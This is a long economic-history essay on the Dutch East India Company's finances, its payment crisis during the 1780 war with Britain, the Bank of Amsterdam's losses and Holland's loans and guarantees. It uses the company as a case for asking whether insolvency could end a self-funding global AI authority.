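# The bankruptcy and nationalization of the Dutch East India Company, and whether insolvency could end a global AI authority

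## The company and how it paid for itself, 1602–1780

The Dutch Republic created the Dutch East India Company (Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie, or VOC) in 1602, and it lasted until the end of 1799. It held the sole Dutch right to trade with Asia, and it also ruled territory, kept soldiers and warships, signed treaties and ran courts. Historians call this kind of body a chartered company, because a state charter grants it a trade monopoly and powers of government. Over two centuries the VOC fitted out some 4,700 ships and carried about 970,000 people from Europe, and for most of that time it met its costs from its own trade. Then a war with Britain cut off its income, the Dutch provinces kept it going for some fifteen years, and the state took it over.

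The Dutch East India Company (VOC) governed, kept an army and earned its own income. It is one of the few such bodies with a long enough record to help show whether running out of money can end them. The same question would apply to a global AI authority, an international body with power to license, restrict or itself run advanced AI. If such an authority funded itself, governments could not close it by withholding their contributions, and insolvency would be one of the remaining ways it could fail.

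### The charter

Before 1602, six Dutch companies sent ships to Asia, and competition between them was reducing their profits. The Republic was also at war with the king of Spain and Portugal. The historian Femme Gaastra explains in the Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie* that the government forced the merchants to merge because one large company could be a military and economic weapon in that war. The States General, the assembly of all the Dutch provinces, granted the merged company its charter on 20 March 1602. The charter's preamble attributes the country's prosperity principally to trade (Reynders 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*).

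For twenty-one years, the grant barred all other Dutch ships from trading east of the Cape of Good Hope as far as the Straits of Magellan, at the tip of South America. The company could build forts there, employ soldiers, conclude treaties with Asian rulers and appoint judges. Its sovereign rights came from a single article, number 35, in a document otherwise full of business clauses, according to *The Rise of the Company-State*, a commentary on the founding charters. The English East India Company's charter of 1600 did not explicitly grant the power to make war and conduct diplomacy.

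Because the charter had a time limit, the States General had regular chances to refuse renewal or rewrite the terms, but up to 1780 it did neither seriously. At the first renewal, in 1622–23, shareholders who had complained about unpaid dividends and accounts they could not inspect won a little more say. Later renewals turned into bargaining among towns and provinces. In the 1640s Haarlem and Leiden each obtained a director's seat at Amsterdam in return for supporting the company, and other towns and provinces also secured places. In wartime the States General sometimes asked for money or naval help. The talks did not touch on the company's conduct in Asia until late in the eighteenth century. This bargaining probably made the company harder to close, because more towns would have lost a seat if it did.

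Shareholders had even less power to close the company. The charter promised to return their money after ten years and let them reinvest, but the directors ignored this promise with the support of the States General. The original investment became permanent, and shareholders who wanted to leave had to sell their shares to someone else. That investment was 6,440,200 guilders and never grew (Gaastra, *The Amsterdam Capital Market and the Dutch East India Company*). The company had to raise any further money from profits or loans.

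### Chambers, directors and Batavia

The six old companies survived inside the new one as chambers, each with its own directors, ships, warehouses and sales. Amsterdam did half of the business, Zeeland a quarter, and Delft, Rotterdam, Hoorn and Enkhuizen a sixteenth each. The central board, the Gentlemen Seventeen, had eight delegates from Amsterdam, four from Zeeland and one from each of the smaller chambers. The seventeenth seat rotated among the chambers other than Amsterdam, so that Amsterdam could never outvote the rest. The board met two or three times a year and had no staff of its own, but its decisions bound the chambers.

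In the chamber cities, the burgomasters, who headed the city government, chose the directors from a short list. Of the twenty directors at Amsterdam, five or six were usually serving or former burgomasters. The same small group also controlled the Bank of Amsterdam, the city-owned bank through which merchants settled large payments. In 1681 Joan Hudde, who was both a company director and the city's leading burgomaster, pointed out that the company could borrow from the Bank at 4 per cent. It had been paying 5 per cent to its own directors, who gave themselves the first chance to lend. The next year the burgomasters let the Bank lend the company up to 1.7 million guilders, a limit that rose to 3 million in 1698. Because of their ties to the company, the people who ran the Bank had every reason not to press it for repayment.

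In Asia a Governor-General and a council ruled from Batavia, now Jakarta, which the company founded in 1619. All other posts answered to them. According to Gaastra's *De VOC als voorloper van de koloniale staat* (The VOC as forerunner of the colonial state), they could levy taxes, make war and peace, and issue laws. Asian rulers dealt with Batavia as they would with any state. The English envoy William Temple wrote in 1673 that the company "managed its trade like a Commonwealth, rather than a Trade".

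Batavia also kept its own books, which were not linked to the chambers' books. In the Asian accounts, the company at home appeared as an outside party that sent money and received goods. The full ledgers could reach Amsterdam a year after the summary. No single set of accounts showed whether trade and government together made or lost money, and the directors set the dividend without one. For most of the company's history, they often set it at their spring meeting, before the spring auction and the end of the financial year.

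### One year's money

The company's year began when the return fleet from Asia reached home, normally between mid-August and the end of September. The Gentlemen Seventeen then met to set the auction dates and decide how many ships to send out, how much silver and gold to load, and which goods to order. These ships sailed in stages from September until the following summer. Precious metal was the main cargo, since Europe made very little that Asian merchants would buy. The company's officials spent it, along with what they had earned by trading between Asian ports, on pepper, textiles, coffee, tea and porcelain.

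The large auction came in October or November, after the English company's sales in London had given buyers an idea of prices. A smaller one, for spices and pepper, followed in the spring. Almost all the Dutch company's cash in Europe came from these two auctions.

Shipyards, sailors and silver dealers needed payment long before then. The company bridged the gap with anticipations, short-term loans that it would repay when it sold the next cargo. Merchants who lent this way got priority at the auction, and a better interest rate if they bought goods there. The Bank of Amsterdam also lent to the company, although its charter forbade it. *Death of a Reserve Currency* (Quinn and Roberds, 2014) reconstructs the Bank's accounts from its ledgers and traces one such loan. On 6 April 1775 the company borrowed 100,000 bank florins, which were balances at the Bank and usually traded slightly above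 coin. Eighteen days later it repaid the loan with 150 florins of interest, a rate of 3 per cent a year. Between 1775 and 1777 no anticipation from the Bank ran longer than four months.

The company also had to pay bills of exchange each autumn. Servants who had made money in Asia sent it home by paying it into the company's treasury there and taking a bill, a written promise of payment in the Netherlands. In the eighteenth century these bills came to two or three million guilders a year. That was enough to disturb the market in bank money, and in 1760 the directors decided to pay two-thirds after the autumn sale and the rest after the spring one.

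The anticipations let the company send out one year's fleet while the previous year's was still on its way home. If a fleet failed to arrive, the company still had to repay last year's loans, and this year's ships were already at sea carrying borrowed silver. In the 1770s auction sales averaged about 20 million guilders a year and spending in the Netherlands about 18.7 million, so losing one year's sales would have wiped out the difference between the two for about fifteen years. Even a fleet waiting safely in a neutral port could do much of this harm, because the loans still fell due on the same dates.

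The company had faced the danger of insolvency from the start. Schalk, Gelderblom and Jonker's study of the Enkhuizen chamber, *Schipperen op de Aziatische vaart* (2012), found that during the first twenty years the company's division into six local businesses left a chamber effectively bankrupt if its ships failed to return. The later company could absorb larger losses. Seven ships of the Batavia fleet sank in a gale at the Cape in May 1737, but when the news reached Amsterdam in September the share price fell only from 620 to 580 per cent of face value. The price had fallen much further when England and France attacked the Republic in 1672, from a peak of 572 per cent the year before to 250. The company survived that war, but its Asian business then still earned more than it spent.

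### Illiquid or insolvent

A borrower is illiquid when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, even if it owns more than it owes. It is insolvent when its debts exceed the value of its assets and expected income. More time or a loan can be enough to rescue an illiquid borrower, but an insolvent one needs somebody to give it money or accept a loss.

The economic historians Jan de Vries and Ad van der Woude, in *The First Modern Economy* (1997), put the company's capital in 1780 at 28 million guilders in the Netherlands and 46 million in Asia and at sea. Their net figure after debts is 62 million, which implies debts of only 12 million. Gaastra's work on the capital market gives higher debts, with about 7.6 million in bonds, and 18 million in anticipations when war broke out in December 1780. The two accounts may use different dates or count different things. The table compares the same assets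 with each level of debt.

| Million guilders, 1780 | Lower debt figure | Higher debt figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ships and stocks in the Netherlands | 28 | 28 |
| Trading funds in Asia and goods at sea | 46 | 46 |
| Debts | −12 | −26 |
| Net capital | 62 | 48 |

On either figure the company was solvent on paper. Even if it had written off everything in Asia, its other assets would still have covered the larger debt, though only just. But it could not pay a lender in Amsterdam with half-built ships or with silver in a Batavia warehouse. If a lender had wanted his money in a month when no fleet had come in, the company would have been unable to pay him.

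Book values overstate the worth of a business that is losing its earning power, so the share price is a useful check. In 1777 the shares of the Amsterdam chamber traded at an average of 373 per cent of face value. Applied to the whole share capital, that price values the company at about 24 million guilders, well under half of the 62 million. Shareholders could not break the company up and sell its assets, and they seem to have valued it for its dividend. They were either sceptical of the books or indifferent to them, but they did not think the company was worthless.

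Its lenders were calmer still, accepting interest of 2 or 2½ per cent in 1765, when anticipations peaked at 22 million guilders. Before 1735 anticipations had seldom passed 2 million, and then only briefly. Many lenders did not ask for their money when a loan fell due, so debts meant to last one season became long-term finance. By 1780 the company depended on thousands of separate decisions not to ask for repayment, and it had no fund to repay its lenders if they asked together.

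### Where the reserves went

In the middle of the seventeenth century, the company's operations in Asia paid for themselves and sent home a surplus. Gaastra (1997) calculates in *The Dutch East India Company: A Reluctant Discoverer* that between 1640 and 1688 the chambers received goods that had cost 150 million guilders in Asia and sent out only 120 million in money and goods. Trade between Asian ports supplied the other 30 million. That fifth of the cargoes sold in the Netherlands for about 84 million, more than the 67 million paid to shareholders in dividends.

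From 1692 the Asian branch lost money every year. At first the directors could afford this. Over the ten years to 1702 the branch lost 18 million guilders, partly older losses entered late, while the chambers sent out 25 million more than they got back, and the company's capital in Asia grew. The money came from sales at home, which were becoming less profitable. Gaastra's figures by decade, which rest partly on J. P. de Korte's 1984 study of the company's accounts, show how much the company spent for each guilder it took in.

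| Decade | Spending in the Netherlands (million guilders) | Auction sales (million guilders) | Difference (million guilders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1640–50 | 42.7 | 78.4 | 35.7 |
| 1660–70 | 80.4 | 92.3 | 11.9 |
| 1690–1700 | 106.9 | 127.2 | 20.3 |
| 1720–30 | 172.9 | 185.6 | 12.7 |
| 1750–60 | 184.9 | 188.0 | 3.1 |
| 1760–70 | 198.9 | 213.6 | 14.7 |
| 1770–80 | 186.5 | 199.6 | 13.1 |

The difference is what was left in Europe for dividends and a reserve. It is not profit, because the spending includes new ships and silver for future purchases. Historians have offered several explanations for why it became so small.

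The loss of Asian trade explains the first part of the change. *In the shadow of the company* (Nierstrasz 2008) traces this loss to several causes. The Japanese authorities stopped the export of silver, reduced the gold in their coins and capped the company's trade at Nagasaki. This ruined a profitable circuit in which the company had sold silk in Japan and used the proceeds to buy Indian textiles. The Mughal and Safavid empires broke down, and so did the company's markets in parts of India and Persia. French and English buyers bid against it for Indian goods. In Europe, customers wanted textiles, coffee and tea, which the VOC did not monopolize as it did nutmeg, mace and cloves. De Vries and Van der Woude describe the result as profitless growth. From the 1680s to the 1720s, the tonnage of returning ships rose by 125 per cent, while revenue rose by 78 per cent.

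Yet the Asian trade itself was profitable, earning about 6 million guilders a year until 1760 by Gaastra's estimate. The Asian branch as a whole lost money because garrisons, forts, ships and officials cost more than that. This is the strongest evidence for blaming military and administrative expense, and it matters for any body that tries to fund a government from a business. The company's spending on government was largely fixed, but overheads still grew as trade expanded. Historians disagree about how much of this spending was a mistake. Some argue that the cost of enforcing the spice monopoly consumed its profits and used money that the tea and textile trades needed, while Gaastra thinks the monopoly kept profits high. The Asian accounts do not settle the question because they listed fortifications separately but put all pay under one heading, which makes soldiers' wages hard to distinguish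 from clerks' wages.

The company's dividends can explain why it had no cushion in 1780, whereas high costs in Asia cannot, because it had lived with those costs for almost ninety years. De Vries and Van der Woude find that after 1730 the company paid out more than it earned in every decade except the 1760s. Between 1730 and 1780 its liquid capital fell by 20 million guilders in Europe and 4 million in Asia. This was an average loss of 480,000 guilders a year, or about 7½ per cent of the share capital. The dividend never went below 12½ per cent, so a cut to about 5 per cent would have stopped the decline even in the leanest years. In the 1750s the minimum dividend cost about 8 million guilders, against a cash difference of 3.1 million.

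The 1770s fit this account less well. On the cash figures, sales covered a 12½ per cent dividend with about 5 million guilders to spare, and total debt was lower in 1780 than around 1770. De Vries and Van der Woude must be using a stricter measure of earnings for that decade. On either measure, most of the damage was done before the 1770s. The missing 20 million guilders equalled roughly one year's auction sales, enough to carry the company through one lost season.

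The directors could also have raised money by issuing new shares. According to Nierstrasz, they never considered it, even though the debts had been rising since 1736. Eighteenth-century critics called the directors rentiers, people content to live off their investments. Gaastra finds the charge only partly fair because the directors built up coffee growing on Java and won a large share of the tea trade, though they seem to have lost momentum in the prosperous 1720s and 1730s. Investors were getting steady dividends and did not complain.

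Corruption is the most popular explanation. In a Dutch joke, the company's initials, VOC, stand for *vergaan onder corruptie*, "perished under corruption". The private gains were huge. Gaastra's article on the colonial state cites an anonymous memorandum from the company's last decades on how its resident at Cheribon, on Java, could make 130,000 guilders a year from coffee. That was about a sixth of what all the shareholders together received at a dividend of 12½ per cent. He could do this by taking more coffee from the local rulers than he paid them for, while charging the company for the correct weight. The Javanese bore that loss, and the company's accounts would hardly have shown it.

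Some of what critics called corruption was also legal. From 1743 Governor-General Van Imhoff opened parts of the Asian trade to company employees and taxed them on it, hoping to spare the company the expense of trades that were no longer profitable. Private dealing still did harm where officials competed with their employer or neglected its business, and De Vries and Van der Woude think the VOC suffered more from this than its rivals did. Nobody has produced an estimate of the harm that can be compared with the 20 million guilders lost in Europe. Private dealing is a weaker explanation of the company's position in 1780 than the dividends or the cost of governing.

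The company began missing payments before Britain declared war in December 1780. Quinn and Roberds found that in 1779 it borrowed heavily from the Bank of Amsterdam and repaid some of the loans more than a year late. In 1780 it borrowed heavily again and repaid none of that year's anticipations, making only occasional interest payments.

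## The wartime payment crisis, 1780–1783

The company was already behind on its loans from the Bank of Amsterdam when Britain declared war on the Dutch Republic in December 1780. The quarrel was mainly over Dutch trade with Britain's enemies, not over Asia. Dutch merchants were supplying arms to the American rebels through the Caribbean island of St Eustatius, and timber, rope and other naval stores to France. An old treaty allowed neutral Dutch ships to carry naval stores to Britain's enemies, but Britain seized the ships anyway. The Republic then moved to join the League of Armed Neutrality, a Russian-led group of states that defended neutral shipping, and Britain declared war quickly to keep Russia from aiding the Dutch. Its stated grievances included a draft trade treaty between the Dutch and the Americans, which the British navy had found among the papers of a captured American diplomat.

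### Ships, cargoes and posts

The Dutch navy had only twenty ships of the line and kept most of them in port. Within a few weeks the British had taken more than 200 Dutch merchant ships, with cargoes worth about 15 million guilders, and another 300 were stuck in foreign harbours. Those figures cover all Dutch shipping. The VOC's return ships could no longer reach the Republic, as Thomassen (1985) explains in *Inventaris van de archieven van de Hollandse Staatscommissies*, an inventory of the records of the provincial committees that later supervised the company. The company therefore probably had little to sell at its auctions in 1781 and 1782.

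The company lost five ships in one British raid in July 1781. They had reached the Cape from China and Bengal between 31 March and 25 April, according to the Cultural Heritage Agency of the Netherlands' *Saldanha Bay incident*, and were waiting without an escort in Saldanha Bay, about 100 kilometres north of the Cape settlement. A British squadron under George Johnstone had come to capture the Cape, but a French fleet got there first. On 1 July Johnstone took another VOC ship, the Held Woltemade, and learned from it where the five were. Three weeks later he surprised them and captured four. The fifth, the Middelburg, burned. Its captain had packed it with flammable material so that he could destroy it.

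Swellengrebel, who followed the company's finances, wrote in a letter after September 1787 (*Swellengrebel to P.H. Gilquin*) that the cargoes of two ships in the China trade cost 2.3 million guilders to buy. At that price, the four China cargoes in Saldanha Bay had cost roughly 4.6 million guilders, almost a quarter of a normal year's auction sales, and the company would have sold them for more.

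The British took most of the company's posts in India, including Negapatnam on the south-east coast, and for a time held the harbour of Trincomalee on Ceylon. The VOC was still the largest European colonial power in Asia in the 1770s, but Knaap and den Heijer (2025), in *The Empire's Downfall (1780–1811)*, point out that it had fought only Asian opponents since the Seven Years' War. The war with Britain was the first in which it had to ask the Dutch navy to help defend its possessions. Its garrisons and forts had used up the profits of its Asian trade, yet they could not withstand a European enemy. When peace came, Britain kept Negapatnam and won the right to trade freely in the Dutch East Indies.

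The war also cut off a source of credit. The company had come to buy much of its Bengal cloth with money that British officials and traders in Calcutta wanted to send home, as Gaastra shows in a chapter of Everaert and Parmentier's *Shipping, Factories and Colonization* (1996). The VOC's directors bought bills in London through Anglo-Dutch bankers, sent them to Bengal and cashed them there in rupees. They paid the bankers only after the ships had returned and the company had held its autumn sale. Between 1773 and 1781 these bills supplied 9.4 million guilders, about as much as the silver the directors would otherwise have shipped. The yearly amount grew from 0.4 million to 1.9 million. The directors signed the last of these contracts on 19 December 1780, just before the war began. After that the company needed silver for Bengal again, and it still owed the bankers for bills it had already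 used, another debt whose repayment depended on a fleet getting home.

De Vries and Van der Woude put the company's direct losses in the war at about 43 million guilders. Quinn and Roberds give its debt at the end of the war as 38 million. If the 43 million covers the whole fall in the company's net capital, the part not explained by new borrowing was a loss of assets. On the higher of the two debt figures for 1780, 26 million, the company borrowed another 12 million and lost assets of 31 million, about two-fifths of everything it owned in 1780. On the lower figure, it borrowed another 26 million and lost assets of 17 million. In either case, the company lost a large part of its property and borrowed heavily to replace its income.

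The missing sales do not belong in this total, because goods still in a Batavia warehouse in 1782 could go to auction later. Two years of auctions at the 1770s average would have brought in about 40 million guilders, and a two-year delay in that income was still bad for the company's lenders.

### The moratorium of February 1781

The company entered the war owing about 18 million guilders in advances known as anticipations. Most lenders had been content to leave the money with the company, but now, by Thomassen's account, creditors called in every advance they could demand at short notice.

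In February 1781 the province of Holland allowed the Amsterdam chamber to stop repaying its anticipations. This moratorium postponed the debts without reducing them, and it kept creditors from forcing the company into bankruptcy while its ships were trapped abroad. The other chambers in Holland had to seek the same protection, but the Zeeland chamber did not, according to the inventory of the VOC's records at the Nationaal Archief. The chambers shared the company's losses but differed in who held their debts. Zeeland owed very little to outsiders and large sums to the Amsterdam chamber, which did not force it into default.

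According to the same inventory, the moratorium immediately destroyed the VOC's credit. Lenders had accepted low interest because they could ask for their money back within months. Once Holland had suspended repayment, they could no longer count on that. The company also already owed millions, and its existing creditors would have a claim on any cargo that a new lender's money helped to buy. Lending might still have been worthwhile for the creditors as a group, because without new ships there would be no new cargoes, but it was a bad risk for each of them individually.

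Without new loans the company could not send out its usual fleets. If it sent out less silver in 1781, it would have less tea and cloth to sell in 1783, even if the war had ended by then. It still had to pay its garrisons and officials in Asia. The moratorium protected the company from its old lenders, but it still needed a new lender, and the government was the only candidate.

### The offer of 1782

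In 1782 the company offered to exchange the loans frozen by the moratorium for long-term company bonds guaranteed by the States of Holland. To make the exchange, each creditor had to lend the company a further 50 per cent of what it already owed him. Holland took a pledge of the company's property as security for the guarantee, and began to supervise how the company spent the money.

If the company owed a merchant 100,000 guilders, he would lend it another 50,000 and receive bonds for 150,000. The company would get cash, but its debt to him would rise by half. He would benefit because the guarantee covered his old loan as well as the new one. If he refused, he would keep an unsecured claim of 100,000 on a company that had stopped paying.

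His choice depended on what he thought the two claims were worth. If each guilder of the old debt was worth *r* and each guilder of the new bonds *p*, accepting left him with 150,000*p*, less the 50,000 he had paid in, and refusing left him with 100,000*r*. Accepting was therefore better if *p* was greater than (1 + 2*r*)/3. If he had written off the old loan, the bonds had to be worth more than a third of their face value, and if he still expected to recover half of it, more than two-thirds. The offer was thus most attractive to creditors who had lost faith in the company but still trusted the province.

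What he eventually got depended on how the company paid. The table shows the 1782 value of three outcomes, with later payments discounted at 3 per cent a year, the rate Quinn and Roberds use for safe commercial bills. In the middle row, the company pays nothing until the fourth year and then repays the principal in 33 equal instalments without interest. This is close to what the Bank of Amsterdam recorded for its own bonds.

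| What the company pays on bonds of 150,000 guilders | Value in 1782 | Value after subtracting the new loan of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent interest every year, and the principal in full | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Nothing for three years, then 33 yearly payments of 4,545 | 86,400 | 36,400 |
| Nothing | 0 | −50,000 |

In the middle case, the merchant eventually receives all his principal but recovers little more than a third of the value of his old loan. A default can therefore cost a lender most of a loan's value even if the debt is never formally reduced.

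The offer brought in too little for the company. If every holder of anticipations had accepted, it would have raised 9 million guilders, enough for about six months of the company's normal spending in the Netherlands. That could cover the most urgent bills but not replace two seasons of sales.

### The Bank of Amsterdam

The Bank of Amsterdam stopped making new loans to the company in 1781, but in May 1782 the city formally approved the Bank's participation in the conversion. The Bank lent another 2.5 million florins, and by the end of the year the company owed it 7.7 million, a fifth of the company's total debt.

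The Bank was losing its coin at the same time. Merchants who deposited large silver and gold coins received an account balance and a receipt. For a small fee, the holder of the receipt could buy the same coins back within six months or extend the receipt for another six. For about a hundred years, enough holders had always been willing to extend. But between March 1780 and January 1783, the coin held under receipts fell from 17 million florins to 0.3 million. Quinn and Roberds conjecture that holders feared the Bank would delay returning their coins or raise the fee, or that soldiers would seize them. The withdrawals began before the worst of the lending to the VOC, so the company's default cannot have been the only cause.

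The Bank's total assets stayed near 20 million florins because it created new balances as the old ones disappeared. It created them by lending to the VOC, the city and local merchants, and by buying smaller coins in the market. This made its assets much less safe. Coin covered 95 per cent of customers' balances on average between 1775 and 1779, but only 37 per cent by 1783.

Traders noticed the change, even though the Bank published no accounts. A florin at the Bank had usually been worth 4½ to 5 per cent more than a guilder in ordinary coin. By early 1783 this premium had fallen to about 3 per cent. The Bank sold 3.5 million florins' worth of coin to support the premium, with some success, but had to stop in the summer because it had only 4.4 million left.

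Whether the Bank was also insolvent depended largely on what the VOC's debt was worth. Quinn and Roberds reconstructed the Bank's position in January 1784, including its expected future income. If the company never paid again, the Bank was short by almost 10 million florins. If the company repaid the principal over 33 years without interest, the gap was more than 4 million. Valuing the debt at the auction prices of new company bonds reduced the gap to about 2 million, though this estimate relies on only four such prices and an assumed term for the bonds. The Bank was insolvent in all three calculations, even though they assume that the city would stop taking the Bank's profits, which it never fully did.

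Yet the Bank stayed open for decades. An account holder without a receipt had no right to coin, so he could only sell his balance at a lower price. The VOC's lenders could demand repayment, and the company failed within two months of the start of the war. An institution whose creditors cannot demand repayment can remain insolvent for a long time, and the damage appears as a slow fall in the value of its money.

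The company paid the Bank nothing for three years. When it paid 3 per cent in 1786, the city used the money to reduce the principal and recorded no interest. This was cautious but too slow to help. In November 1790 the Bank's florins fell below the value of ordinary coin for the first time in the crisis. The Bank then offered large account holders silver at a price that amounted to a devaluation of 9 or 10 per cent, but nobody accepted. In January 1791 leading merchants protested to the city that the Bank had created money without silver behind it.

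The city responded in February by authorizing a bond issue of 6 million florins to restore the Bank's capital. Over the following year it bought Bank balances and gave them to the Bank to cancel. This cancelled 6.08 million florins of the Bank's debts to account holders, which should have improved its position by the same amount. But the city also removed assets from the Bank, and Quinn and Roberds traced the result in its ledgers.

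| Where the 6.08 million florins went, 1791–92 | Million florins |
|---|---|
| Improvement in the Bank's capital | 2.42 |
| Repayment of sound loans by Holland and the city's loan office | 1.95 |
| Coin that the city took for itself | 1.71 |

The VOC's debt remained on the books. The Bank's assets now exceeded its liabilities by 1.3 million florins if the company paid in full, but still fell 5 million short if it paid nothing. The rescue had addressed the Bank's shortage of capital without settling who would bear the loss on its largest bad loan. The premium on Bank florins recovered a little, then collapsed. When the French army reached Amsterdam in January 1795, they were trading 25 per cent below ordinary coin. The Bank closed in 1820.

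The city shared the blame with the VOC. It had taken the Bank's profits for generations, which left the Bank without reserves, and it took more during the crisis. But even a bank with large reserves would have struggled to absorb a bad loan of 7.7 million florins. If the government let the company fail, it would now also damage the payment system of the country's main commercial city.

### Was the company insolvent in 1781?

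In February 1781 the company was certainly illiquid, but on paper it was solvent. The war was two months old, and the raid on Saldanha Bay and the fall of Negapatnam were still to come. The company's net capital of 48 or 62 million guilders would have covered even a large early loss of ships. A loan might have saved it, if the lender could have waited for peace and been sure that the ships would come home.

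The case for insolvency rests on the company's earnings. According to Thomassen, it had not closed a year's accounts with a surplus since the second quarter of the century. That is hard to reconcile with the cash surplus of the 1770s, unless the accounts also counted dividends or the losses in Asia. Quinn and Roberds, drawing on De Korte's study of the accounts, report that the cost of fitting out ships exceeded sales revenue in every year from 1780 to 1795. The war and the loss of credit explain at least the first few of those shortfalls. Even the figure for 1780 may include some months of war, because the company's financial year ended after the spring auction.

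The company's arrears to the Bank are more troubling because they began in 1779, when it was still at peace and its fleets were still arriving. A healthy business would not normally have fallen behind in such a year. However, given their ties to the Bank, the directors may have found it the easiest creditor to keep waiting. The arrears are weak evidence of insolvency if the company was paying its private lenders on time in 1780, but if it was late with them too, it was probably failing before the war with Britain began.

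The chambers' records of payments to private lenders in 1779 and 1780 would therefore be the best evidence, if enough of them survive. The price of the company's unguaranteed debt in January 1781 would be almost as useful, because it would show how much investors expected, before the province stepped in, to recover. Bond prices from after 1782 are a poor substitute. In the estimates for January 1784, the difference between valuing the Bank's bonds at auction prices and valuing them at nothing is nearly 8 million florins, roughly their full face value. Buyers were evidently paying close to full price for new company bonds while the company was paying the Bank nothing. If those bonds carried Holland's guarantee, as the bonds of 1782 were supposed to, their prices reflected the province's credit rather than the company's.

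On present evidence, the company was probably short of cash and weak in early 1781, but not yet insolvent. By the peace it was probably insolvent. Subtracting losses of 43 million guilders leaves a net capital of only 5 or 19 million, much of it in Asian stocks and ships that the company could not easily sell. It also faced a new British competitor, had the same garrisons to pay and had no credit of its own. The moratorium helped turn the cash shortage into insolvency, because the company could not trade without borrowing, and its ships and warehouses were worth much less if it did not trade.

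People at the time disagreed for years about whether the company could recover. Swellengrebel reported that some still thought a temporary loan, wisely spent, could restore it within twenty-five years, and he replied that they were flattering themselves. The company was then trying to borrow a million guilders for four months at 4 per cent. Investors had pledged 700,000, less than a third of what it needed to fill two ships in China.

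## Fifteen years of state support, 1782–1795

A firm that cannot raise a million guilders for four months would normally have to close. The VOC stayed open because the provinces lent it money and promised to repay other lenders if it could not. Thomassen estimates that Holland alone gave or guaranteed three quarters of the company's loans after 1780. He counts loans and guarantees together because they had the same effect in the end. A guarantee is easier for a government to approve than a loan because it costs nothing up front, but the government has to pay if the borrower does not.

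### Why Holland kept lending

The province of Holland could not let the company collapse because too many people there had invested in it and the Asian trade mattered too much, according to *The Orange Restoration. Downfall of the Republic, 1788-1795*, a chapter of an older general history. The chamber cities also depended partly on the company's shipyards and warehouses, and the Bank of Amsterdam had lent the company 7.7 million florins that the bank could not recover.

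In May 1782 Holland acquired a further reason to keep the company open, when it took all the company's goods, merchandise and income as security for its help. A lender can normally sell pledged property if the borrower fails, but much of the VOC's property was valuable only while the company was trading. Cloves and nutmeg sold for high prices because the company controlled the supply, and goods in a Batavia warehouse were worth little in Amsterdam without a ship and a crew to bring them there. Closing the company would also have stopped the pledged income, so Holland would have destroyed a good part of its own security.

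The pledge also made it harder for the company to borrow from anyone else. New lenders would have ranked behind the province, so they had good reason to insist on a guarantee, and each guarantee increased the amount Holland could lose.

A simple calculation shows how this could keep a province lending. Suppose Holland has 38 million guilders at stake and would recover 30 per cent of it, or 11.4 million, if the company failed today. Suppose another 10 million would keep the company going and raise the recovery to 50 per cent. Holland would then get back 24 million of its 48 million. After subtracting the new loan, that leaves 14 million, which is 2.6 million more than if it had refused to lend. A lender with no earlier stake would lose 5 million on the same loan.

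Providing the new 10 million makes sense only if the recovery rises. If the money just pays for another year's losses and the recovery stays at 30 per cent, Holland loses 7 million of it and faces the same choice a year later with 48 million at stake.

### Loans, guarantees and debt

The percentages in that example are invented, but the 38 million comes from *The Orange Restoration*, which gives it as the amount of Holland's guarantee and also lists an advance of 8 million. It gives no precise date for either. *The Activities of S.C. Nederburgh as Commissioner-General (1791–1799)* (1985), an article on an official whom the company sent to reform its Asian government, reports that Holland gave 21 million in aid in 1788 on the basis of a reform plan. The other entries in the table come from Thomassen's inventory, which lists the papers on each loan.

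| Date | Form of support | Million guilders |
|---|---|---|
| Undated, before 1790 | Advance by Holland | 8 |
| Undated, before 1790 | Guarantee by Holland of company debt | 38 |
| December 1783 | Loan raised by Holland for the company, due in December 1791 | 5 |
| 1788 | Aid from Holland | 21 |
| July 1790 | Guarantee of new company bonds | 10 |
| 1791 | Guarantee of a loan to repay the one of 1783 | 5 |
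| Late 1791 | Guarantee of a further loan | 6–7 |
| November 1792 | Guarantee by Holland and Zeeland of a loan that failed | 4 |
| February–June 1793 | Temporary help from Holland, of which it paid out 0.5 million | up to 4 |
| July 1793 | Guarantee of bills of exchange, to repay Holland's advances | 4 |
| 1794 | Guarantee of more bills of exchange | 3.5 |

Adding up the column would count some of the money twice. The 5 million of 1791 only replaced an older loan, and the two undated totals probably include some of the dated items. Based on the higher of the two figures for 1780, the company's debt rose by about 65 million between the outbreak of war and the spring of 1790. Three quarters of that is 49 million, which is close to the 46 million sum of the two undated totals, so those totals probably include the 21 million of 1788.

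In the winter of 1791–92, eleven years after the default, some lenders from before the war were still waiting for a settlement. Holland and Zeeland let the remaining holders of old anticipations exchange them for guaranteed bonds, and extended the suspension of payments by another six months.

The sources disagree more seriously about the total debt. The figure most often repeated, about 85 million guilders in 1790, appears in *The Orange Restoration*. The article on Nederburgh, which relies on De Korte's study of the accounts, gives 91.1 million. Country Studies' *VOC Bankruptcy and the British Occupation* reports that the States General discovered a "deficit" of some 74 million in 1789. The last column of the table shows what a year's interest would have been at 3 per cent.

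| Date | Million guilders | What the figure counts | Source | Interest at 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the war | 38 | Total debt | Quinn and Roberds | 1.1 |
| 1789 | 74 | A "deficit", not defined | Country Studies | – |
| 1790 | 85 | Indebtedness, not defined | *The Orange Restoration* | 2.6 |
| End of the financial year 1789–90 | 91.1 | Debts in the Netherlands | *The Activities of S.C. Nederburgh* | 2.7 |

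The best figure is the 91.1 million, because it has a date and a definition and can be traced to the company's books. The company's deficit in 1789–90 was 11.3 million. If it borrowed that whole amount, it had owed about 80 million a year earlier and passed 85 million in the autumn of 1789, so somebody writing in 1790 with accounts a few months old could easily have given the figure of 85 million. The 74 million may be an earlier total, or it may be debts minus some of the company's assets, so it should not be put in a series with the others.

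By either figure for 1790, the debt had more than doubled since the end of the war. If the deficit continued at its 1789–90 rate, the provinces' 21 million guilders would cover less than two years, and in the summer of 1790 the company needed another 10 million.

### The supervisory commissions

Holland tried to control how the company spent the money. In June 1782 the province appointed a commission to check the use of its loans and guarantees. *The Orange Restoration* puts this in June 1783, but Thomassen's date of 1782 is more likely to be right because he worked from the commissions' own records and the provinces' resolutions.

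The first commission also wanted Holland to have a say in running the company. It proposed adding to the management either commissioners, most of them chosen by Holland, or sworn representatives of the large shareholders. The directors wanted no government interference. Zeeland, which had insisted in 1602 on rules to keep Amsterdam from outvoting the rest, did not want Holland to become even stronger. After four years the commission had achieved only one change, the addition of six directors to the Amsterdam chamber in 1786. According to the Nationaal Archief, the original plan had also included new directors for Zeeland, but Zeeland refused them.

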